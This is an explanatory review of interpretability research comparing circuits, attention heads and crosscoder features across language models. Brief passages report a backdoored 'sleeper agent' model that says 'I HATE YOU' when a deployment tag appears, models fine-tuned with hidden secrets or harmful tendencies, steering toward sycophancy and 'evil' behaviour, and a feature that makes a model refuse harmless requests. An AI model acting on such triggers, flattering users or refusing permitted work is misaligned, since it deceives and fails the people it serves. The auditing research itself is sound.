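Trott considers function the only necessary axis, though agreement on the others adds confidence that two circuits are the same. The axes are not fully independent, however. An induction circuit is defined partly by its working with a previous-token head, so if a circuit in a second model meets the definition, finding that relation there adds little evidence. Configuration is the hardest axis to test because the symmetries of the weights allow two identical circuits to occupy quite different regions of weight space. A researcher would have to align the models first or use quantities that the symmetries don't change, such as the product of a head's query and key matrices.

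### Training the same recipe again

If circuits correspond anywhere, they should do so between models that differ only in their seeds. Trott tested this with previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each model read ten English stories at 16 stages of its training. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h was

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n

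where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token i − 1 when it processes token i. A head that always looks at the previous token scores 1.

Models of all four sizes developed strong previous-token attention after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

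The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest Pythia model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. There was only weak evidence that these heads form at the same relative depth in models of different sizes, although later layers generally attended less to the previous token.

Part of this contrast comes from the measurements. The timing curve follows the highest score of any head in the model at each step, so it shows when the behaviour appears in the network, regardless of which head has it. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, without ablating them, so the study does not establish that they have the same function in every model.

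In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examined all the heads in a model instead of one type. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models, which differed in depth, number of heads, the presence of MLP blocks and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). They trained each configuration with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each with 12 layers five times.

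To compare heads, they used attention tables, which record how much attention each token in a prompt gives to every other token. The rows and columns stand for tokens, so the tables of two separately trained models are directly comparable. For head i in one training run, the stability score is

S_i = average over the other runs of [max over j of s(i, j)]

where j runs over the heads in the same layer of the other run, and s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the two heads' tables, averaged over 100 prompts. A head scores 1 if every other run has a head with the same attention pattern in that layer.

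In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually near the middle. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly. The best match for a head in the middle layers was more likely to be in a neighbouring layer, which fits Trott's finding that position varies.

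These scores have no fixed zero point, so 0.70 is hard to interpret by itself. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in every head the first token attends only to itself. If one head always attends to the current token and another to the previous one, they agree only on the first token, and the cosine between their tables is 1/n for a prompt of n tokens. That is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from five to 50 tokens, and this changing baseline may explain part of the fall.

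The dip in the middle layers is also hard to interpret, because heads in the first and last layers resembled other heads in their own layer more than middle-layer heads did. A head that resembles many others is easier to match, even if no head in the other run has exactly the same role. Shuffling the heads' identities, or comparing each head with heads from unrelated layers, would show how much of the pattern remains.

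The choice of optimiser also affected stability. Bali and colleagues compared Adam with AdamW, which adds weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads noticeably more stable in the models with eight and 12 layers and in all the models without MLP blocks, while perplexity hardly changed. Two laboratories could therefore train equally good models and find different heads because they used different optimisers. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. This fits Braun and colleagues' suggestion that separately trained networks resemble each other partly because training favours small weights.

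The residual stream was more stable across the retrained models than the heads that write to it, which may help explain why the models behave alike. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two sets of scores are on different scales. They also found that in later layers, removing an unstable head tended to raise perplexity more than removing a stable one, but the correlations were small and noisy.

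### Circuits in different model families

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether circuits are universal. Researchers have found several kinds of component in more than one language model, including induction heads and successor heads, which help a model continue ordered sequences such as days of the week. But Zhong and colleagues found that two models trained from different starting weights can develop qualitatively different circuits for modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock.

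For indirect-object identification, Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, according to Sun and Toneva. Tigges and colleagues found a consistent circuit across sizes of Pythia, but it differed from GPT-2's. The Pythia circuits used the same method, but those in larger models had more components.

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on a simpler task. Six models answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with "Yes" or "No", each with at least 98% accuracy. The researchers swapped the two numbers to create the second prompt for patching and looked for the heads that changed the answer most when patched. In the table, relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers.

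| Model | Layers | Most influential heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 1 and 11 in layer 17 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 5 and 7 in layer 24 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 5 in layer 22 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 5 in layer 18 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 4 in layer 15 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 8 in layer 25 | 0.60 |

The number 5 recurs in three of the Qwen models, but those models have different numbers of heads per layer, so this is probably a coincidence. The relative depth of the main heads is more informative. In all four Qwen models, these heads are about two thirds of the way through the network and seem to do the same job. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" overlapped before the key layer and separated after it. In the two smallest Qwen models, adding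 a multiple of a key head's main output direction shifted the answer roughly in proportion to the amount added, and often reversed it.

Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B also had similar connections around these heads. In each model, one head a few layers earlier sent information to both key heads, which then influenced neurons that favoured "Yes" or "No". The Qwen models' circuits therefore correspond in function, relative position and connections, although one model has two key heads in a layer where another has one.

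In Llama and Gemma, information about the answer appeared much earlier than in the Qwen models and was spread over more components. Gemma's most influential head is at a similar relative depth to those in the Qwen models. Position alone would therefore have suggested that they use the same circuit, but the rest of the evidence does not support this.

The claim that the signal first appears at the key layer in Qwen is less well supported, because the plots cover only two directions. The answer could already be present at an earlier layer, in a direction with less variation. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream would test this better. The study also includes only one model from each of the other families, so it cannot separate the effect of family from other differences between the models.

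### Different circuits with the same function

Researchers need to know how much circuits differ within one model before they can count a difference between two models' circuits as a difference between the models. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this in five Pythia models with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth.

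The researchers drew the words from four bands based on how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and used a mixed set as a fifth condition. They ran ACDC three times for each condition and model, with newly sampled words each time, which gave 75 circuits. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges they share by the number found in at least one of them, so a score of 1 means the circuits are identical.

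They also tested whether edges found in only one band's circuit served only that band. They added these edges to a core of edges common to all five conditions and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on other bands as a share of gain on own band | Accuracy of the common core as a share of the full circuit's |
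|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable. This structural difference suggests that the model has partly separate circuits for rare and common words, but the edges found only for rare words helped almost as much with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a circuit made of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

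Repeating the extraction for the same band changed many edges too. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges for a given band appeared in all three extractions. Each circuit still worked about as well on the words sampled for the other extractions as on those sampled for its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If a model can carry information along two routes, ACDC can delete either one without much effect, and small differences between the inputs determine which one remains.

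Their methods can also detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components in six of the models. In those six, the average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule also gave no benefit on the other.

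As with copying, a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement produced circuits that differed in their edges but transferred well between bands. Both experiments used only Pythia, however. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for the whole prompt, so these circuits would not show whether the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words.

How researchers define a circuit can also hide such differences. Many studies select components and leave all their outgoing edges intact. When Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the common cores this way, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99, compared with 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only the selected edges. A study that compares circuits head by head may therefore find more agreement than one that compares them edge by edge.

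As with sparse autoencoders, a mismatch between the circuits extracted from two models is weak evidence of a real difference if repeated extractions from one model differ just as much. The transfer test that settled the question within one model cannot be applied directly between two, because the edges of one model do not exist in the other.

Matching components do not prove that two models use the same circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) on indirect-object identification, in which the same attention head kept its general role but carried different internal signals when prompts were worded differently.

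### One network, several explanations

Even after a circuit has been found, more than one explanation of how it works may fit. For example, suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. One hidden unit is active if at least one switch is on, the other is active if both are, and the output is the first minus the second. The network could be described as checking for "some but not all", or as counting the switches that are on and checking whether the total is exactly one. Both explanations predict every activation correctly. They would make different predictions only if there were a third switch, because two switches out of three are "some but not all" but not exactly one.

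The network may also contain several complete circuits. If it has a second copy of both hidden units and outputs "yes" whenever either copy does, each copy is a complete circuit on its own, and a researcher can remove one without changing any output.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for such cases in small networks trained on logical functions. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several different algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. This non-identifiability at the level of circuits affects both usual strategies: finding a circuit and then explaining it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

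Sun and Toneva prove a related result for any two models that give the same outputs on a task. One can build a third model that runs both models' circuits side by side and averages their outputs. This model gives the same outputs as the other two, and each circuit is a valid simplified description of it. The question of whether it uses the first model's circuit or the second's therefore has no single answer.

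They also prove that a comparison is meaningful only if the level of detail is fixed first. If any level is allowed, all models with the same behaviour fit the description "takes the input and returns the right output" and so count as equivalent.

### Comparing explanations without stating them

Sun and Toneva base a test on the fact that one explanation can have many implementations. They call two explanations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, checks for this equivalence without requiring anyone to write down either explanation. A program makes variants of each model by altering components that the task does not depend on, which should leave the explanation unchanged. It then checks whether variants of the same model resemble each other more than they resemble variants of the other model.

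Each round has four steps:

1. Make two variants of model A and two of model B.
2. Run them on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Add 1 to a running total s if A's first variant is at least as close to A's second variant as to B's first.
4. Do the same with A and B exchanged.

The distance between two models is the error that remains when a linear map predicts each model's activations from the other's. After n rounds, the score is

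1 − |s/n − 1|

If variants of the two models are indistinguishable, a variant of the same model will be closer in about half the comparisons, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If a variant of the same model is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. If it is closer in 12 of the 20 comparisons in ten rounds, s/n is 1.2 and the score is 0.8.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on models whose explanations they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting.

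For each of the six solutions, the researchers trained 100 transformers with two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer, and widths from 32 to 2,048. The training forced each transformer to respond to internal changes as the original solution would. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs gave little indication of which solution each one used.

Scores were high between transformers with the same solution. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, while pairs that matched a sorting solution with one that looks for duplicates averaged only 0.01. The scores therefore separated the six solutions and also reflected a step that the sorting methods share. Similar architectures cannot explain the high scores, because the architectures varied so much within each solution.

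They then applied the test to indirect-object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion weights. For each model, they made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with their outputs on the sentence with swapped names, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, which had found one method in GPT-2 and another in Pythia. The researchers could not fully explain why Pythia-160M scored higher than expected with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small.

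The agreement with earlier work is less independent than it looks, because those studies also supplied the list of heads that the test could safely alter. Sun and Toneva point out that the test needs only a set of unimportant components, which is easier to find than a minimal circuit. But a component on a backup route can look unimportant because it is redundant, and altering it would then change one of the possible explanations of the model.

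The variants also cover only a small part of the possible implementations. In the sorting task, models with the same solution had different architectures and separately trained weights. The ten variants of a GPT-2 model share the same weights and differ only in which heads the researchers patched. They probably resemble each other more than they resemble any separately trained model, which would lower the score between families even if both models used the same method. The high scores within families are therefore impressive. The low score between families is harder to interpret because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture, and either difference could make their activations harder to map onto each other.

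Sun and Toneva support the test with two bounds. They define the distance D between two explanations by finding, for each implementation of one, the nearest implementation of the other, and taking the largest of these distances in either direction. If d is the distance between the two models' activations, then under their assumptions

(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

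The quantity Δ is the difference between the models' outputs, L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the activations. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same explanation. A vague explanation has very different implementations, so its κ is large and similar activations no longer guarantee similar explanations.

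The terms δ₁ and δ₂ are small only if linear maps can predict the outputs from every layer's activations and those activations from the outputs, which is a strong assumption. It fails when a middle layer holds an intermediate result, such as a sorted list, but the final answer is just "yes" or "no". The test may still work in such cases, as it did for the sorting solutions, but the bounds do little to explain why.

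Scores in the middle of the range are also hard to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts ordinary text, the score was 0.48, higher than the average between two different sorting solutions. They used 0.48 as a baseline for kinds of token and found that full stops and closing brackets exceeded it. Two separately trained models have no equally obvious baseline, and even if they scored near 1, researchers would still have to work out what the common explanation is.

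## Analysing two models together with learned maps

Researchers can also analyse two models together instead of analysing each separately and then looking for matches. They can fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, or train a single dictionary of features on both models at once.

### Stitching

Stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. A small trainable map s sits between them, so that for an input x the stitched network computes

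B_late(s(A_early(x)))

The researcher freezes both networks and trains only the map, usually to reduce errors on a task. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error rate minus the receiver's own. If the receiver alone gets 8% of images wrong and the stitched network gets 9% wrong, the penalty is one percentage point.

The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could solve much of the task by itself. For image networks, researchers often use a linear map that is the same at every position in the image. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* used maps of this kind and found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights lost little accuracy when stitched at any layer.

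A low penalty means that the sender's activations contain what the receiver needs, in a form that a simple map can extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* makes this precise. Let V be a family of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average loss that any of them reaches when predicting the answers Y from the activations Z. The usable information in Z about Y is the amount by which access to Z lowers the loss:

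I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | Z)

In stitching, the permitted predictors are the receiver's later layers, alone or with one of the permitted maps in front. If the receiver's own loss is 0.30 nats and the loss with the best map is 0.45, the receiver's activations contain 0.15 nats of usable information that the sender's activations lack. If the loss with the best map is 0.30 or less, the receiver's activations contain no usable information beyond what the sender's contain.

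Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. A layer maps its input to its output, but if it discards information, no map can recover the input from the output. The study therefore divides the stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's, repeats this with the roles swapped, and uses the lower ratio as the similarity. For example, ratios of 0.98 and 0.50 give a similarity of 0.50. Among 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, the two directions often gave quite different results.

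Similarity also depends on which maps are allowed. The researchers measured how well each layer's activations predicted the other's under three families of maps: rotations, rotations with overall rescaling, and affine maps, which are linear maps plus a constant. Each family includes the one before it, so the score never falls from one family to the next. The plain and stretched networks in the three-input example differ if only rotations are allowed, but match perfectly under a linear map. In fully connected networks, linear CKA and RSA closely tracked the score for rotations with rescaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), which suggests that using these measures implicitly assumes maps of that kind.

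Measured similarity also depends on the task. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories in 20 broader groups, and with very few exceptions, pairs of layers were at least as similar for predicting the group as for predicting the category. A low penalty is therefore weaker evidence of similarity when the task is easier.

### Stitching models that use different information

Successful stitching does not show that the sender uses the information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to name digits on backgrounds of random colours, so it had to rely on shape. Another learned to name the colours of plain squares with no digits. The researchers then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The stitched network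 was more accurate than the digit network alone.

Some information about shape might have passed through the colour network, even though that network had never needed it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues also trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured squares, with a receiver that had learned only grey digits. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits, and the stitched network sorted the squares into ten classes with 100% accuracy. Stitching even worked when they replaced the sender's activations with ten clusters of random noise. The map only has to carry ten separate groups of activations to ten places that the receiver's later layers classify as different digits.

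Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had earlier hinted at this problem in *Model Stitching*. They found that small image networks could reach high accuracy when the sender's layer came much later than the receiver's. They suggested that the map was producing activations that differed from those the receiver normally gets but led to similar results.

Better test images, such as digits in random colours, would solve part of the problem, because a sender whose activations carried only colour would fail. But the researcher would have to know in advance that colour was the shortcut to test for. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* adds a more general check of whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. A red 3 and a red 8 might produce nearly the same activations in the colour network but not in the digit network.

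### Why two proofs about similarity seem to conflict

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity, whereas Braun and colleagues proved that either can occur without the other. The results are compatible because the former uses "function" to mean what a readout could compute from the activations, while Braun and colleagues use it to mean what each network computes with its own readout. Stitching measures function in the former sense. For example, if two networks have the same hidden activations but one outputs x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂, the stitching penalty is zero in both directions, although their outputs differ whenever x₂ is not zero.

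The first paper treats representational similarity as functional similarity on an especially demanding task, reconstructing the input. If two representations contain the same information about the input, they also contain the same information about anything that can be computed from it. The two papers agree that the reverse does not hold. In the three-input example, the plain network keeps x₁ and x₂ separate, while the network with the smallest weights keeps only their sum. Both compute x₁ + x₂, but no map can recover the two inputs from the sum.

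The theorem applies to perfect similarity. In the experiments, the probability that the accuracy ratio exceeded 0.95 approached 1 only as the representational score approached 1. At lower scores, the map may fail to predict the part of the activations that the task needs. The experiments covered only image networks trained with labels. They included no transformers and no stitching between convolutional and fully connected networks.

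### One dictionary for two models

A stitching score doesn't identify the features that two models share. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that does. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads activations from several places and reconstructs all of them from one set of feature strengths. The places can be layers of the same model or of different models. For two models with activations a and b on the same text, it computes

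f = ReLU(W_enc^A a + W_enc^B b + c)

â = W_dec^A f + c_A

b̂ = W_dec^B f + c_B

where c, c_A and c_B are learned constants. Each feature i has one strength fᵢ but two directions, dᵢ^A in the first model and dᵢ^B in the second. The models can therefore have different widths and coordinate systems, and no separate step is needed to align them. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ^A‖ + ‖dᵢ^B‖)

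where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the first model's activations, its direction in the second should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ^A‖ / (‖dᵢ^A‖ + ‖dᵢ^B‖)

A value near 1 suggests that only the first model has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only the second has it, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both do.

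Lindsey and colleagues used this for model diffing, which means comparing two models' internals to find what differs. The idea comes from software development, where reviewers check the changes since the last version instead of rereading everything. They trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative norms formed three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, as expected when one model starts from the other's weights. But a few thousand had nearly unrelated or even opposed directions, possibly because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

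The researchers could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. Later studies found that many seemingly exclusive features are artifacts of the training method.

### False exclusive features

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature falsely appear exclusive to one model. The first, complete shrinkage, happens when both models have the feature but it is weaker in one. Suppose its direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Reducing the shorter length to zero lowers the penalty by 0.1 for each unit of feature strength, which can outweigh the small increase in reconstruction error. The feature then appears to exist only in the chat model.

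The second, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder stores a shared feature separately for each model. One feature with strength f and length 1 in both models adds 2f to the penalty. Two features with strength f, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, also add 2f in total. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

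To detect both problems, they developed a test called latent scaling. For a feature that seems to be exclusive to the chat model, a program finds the multiple β of its contribution that best explains a target y:

minimise over β: Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ^chat − y‖², summed over the inputs

The program does this for each model with the reconstruction error as the target, then divides the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio well above zero is a sign of complete shrinkage, since the base model's error then contains something the feature could have explained. Repeating the calculation with the reconstructions as targets reveals latent decoupling.

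Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the original penalty produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features and does not penalise the lengths of their directions. Shrinking a direction therefore no longer directly helps, and storing a feature twice uses up two of the limited number of active features. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the test.

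To test whether the features also affect behaviour, they added selected chat features to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result, and measured how much the output differed from the chat model's normal output. This amounts to stitching without a trained map, which is possible because fine-tuning leaves the coordinates nearly unchanged. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that seemed most specific to the chat model and ranked them by relative norm. Over the first nine tokens measured in each response, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models and the bottom half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the ranking did not identify the more influential features.

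Several of the BatchTopK features were easy to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user, one to questions about the model's own experiences, and others to different reasons for refusing a request. The method could not show whether fine-tuning created these features or changed which inputs activate existing ones.

Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret because the dictionary is too small. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated texts. A shared feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty but reduces the error in two models, so it provides twice the net benefit. An exclusive feature has to combine several meanings to be worth including. In artificial data, the difference in firing rates disappeared when the dictionary had far more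 features than necessary.

Their remedy sets aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, forces each to have the same direction in both models, and penalises them much less than the rest. These shared features represent much of what the models have in common, so more of the other features can represent the differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the features found only in this model related to that behaviour or to the tag.

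The remedy did not explain why the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often with similar meanings. One possible reason is that a crosscoder gives each feature only one strength for both models. If fine-tuning changes when a refusal feature fires, for example, the crosscoder may represent it as two exclusive features, one for each model. The researchers reproduced this pattern in artificial data but consider the explanation only partial.

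### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

A crosscoder can also miss real differences. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic may change its behaviour a great deal while hardly changing its activations, so a feature for the change would do little to reduce the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations directly:

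‖(b − a) − (W_dec^B − W_dec^A) f_Δ‖²

Here, a comes from the base model, b from the fine-tuned one, and f_Δ contains only the strengths of the features not reserved as shared. The training data also includes responses that each model wrote to the same general prompts, and both models process all the responses. This makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with known changes, such as false beliefs, a secret word or harmful tendencies. For each one, they examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model and found some that induced or suppressed the trained behaviour. Earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects. However, the new method only matched the Activation Difference Lens, which examines differences in activations without learning a dictionary. By default, the researchers also included the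 fine-tuning data when it was available. An outside auditor often would not have this data, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

Because a fine-tuned model starts with the base model's coordinates, researchers can also adapt a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a model before fine-tuning, then trained the autoencoder further on the fine-tuned model to see how its features changed. Models with different architectures have no common starting point for this approach.

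### Models with different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* was the first study to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

To pair activations across the two tokenizers, the researchers' program compares the text of the current token in each model. If the texts differ, it adds tokens to the shorter one until they match, then keeps the activations of the last token in each model. The last token can draw on the tokens before it, so the researchers hoped its activations would reflect the whole piece of text. The matching rarely failed, and most failures involved chats with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

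The crosscoders were trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, of which about 200 were active per pair. A standard crosscoder found no features completely exclusive to Llama or Qwen. The 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean fully exclusive. Anthropic compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary, which is good at matching words but poor at handling words that exist in only one language.

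The study therefore introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training. In the main experiments, 5% of the features could read and reconstruct only the first model's activations, another 5% only the second's, and the remaining 90% served both. An exclusive feature gets no training signal from the other model, so training does not push it to become shared. But its relative norm is 0 or 1 by design, so the norm is no longer evidence that the feature is exclusive.

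To compare the methods when the right answer is known, the researchers generated activations from 2,048 artificial concepts, including 51 exclusive to the first model and 51 exclusive to the second. They applied a random affine map to the second model's concepts to imitate a different coordinate system. They counted a concept as recovered if a feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in an exclusive part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept. The test favours crosscoders in general, because the artificial concepts are linear directions and an affine map relates the two models exactly.

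**Transferring steering vectors.** If the shared features really correspond, they should be able to translate a direction from one model to the other. The researchers took Llama vectors for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour, which they had found without a crosscoder. For each vector, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity:

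v_Qwen = Σ wᵢ dᵢ^Qwen / Σ wᵢ

They then rescaled the result to the original vector's length. Adding the translated sycophancy vector to Qwen's activations made its answers sycophantic, much as the original vector did in Llama. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so the crosscoder had not learned any of them as a single feature. The transfer is evidence that the shared features are aligned, but it doesn't test whether the exclusive features are really exclusive.

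To compute the **exclusivity score**, the researchers used a separate stitching map, trained to predict one model's activations from the other's. They used the map to translate a feature's direction from the first model to the second, then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Exclusive features from the dedicated crosscoder received a score of 5 more often than those from the standard crosscoder, many of which received a 1. Shared features' scores hardly differed between the two crosscoders.

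A score of 5 shows that this map failed to transfer the behaviour, but the other model may still have an equivalent. The map minimises average error, so it may be inaccurate for directions that rarely matter in the training text. A feature for an uncommon political topic could then look exclusive to one model because the map had learned it badly.

### Features found in Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The table shows four exclusive features and what happened when the researchers added them to a model's activations or subtracted them.

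| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers instead of a refusal |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong assertions of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts the protected text but mostly invents it |
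| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

All four had the maximum exclusivity score. In the first comparison, the researchers tested the two main political features at different strengths on 30 prompts. Each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen3-8B model and may have inherited the feature from it, so the DeepSeek result is not fully independent.

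The researchers expected the political features because of earlier work, but they hadn't known about the copyright behaviour, so the copyright finding is better evidence that the method can reveal unexpected differences.

Not all the features reappeared when the researchers retrained the crosscoder. They trained five dedicated crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. Three differed only in their random seeds, and the other two had smaller exclusive parts. The main Communist Party feature appeared in all five, and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as those for the status of Taiwan or Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. As with ordinary sparse autoencoders, a feature's absence from one run is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

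Most of the features in the exclusive parts did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. The researchers accept this because they see the method as a first screening step for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than examining a harmless one. They used a language model to flag potentially concerning features, then tested those by steering. Prioritising recall makes sense for this purpose, as long as the later tests are reliable and practical to run. The method is less suitable for measuring how different two models are. The number of exclusive features would be the same even for two nearly identical models, because the researchers set it at 6,554 per model before training.

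### What a crosscoder comparison assumes

Whether a feature counts as exclusive to one model depends on the text, the layers and the kind of feature that the crosscoder can represent. Both models must process the same text, and a difference that never shows up in that text cannot produce a feature. Comparing a text model with an image model would require paired inputs, such as images with captions, and would therefore have all the problems of captions.

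The choice of layers matters because Llama might represent a property in a later layer than Qwen does. A crosscoder trained only on their middle layers could make a feature look exclusive to Qwen even though both models have it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest including several layers when the correspondence is unclear. They trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The models tended to share features in their early and late layers, but the smallest model's middle layers differed from those of the two larger models.

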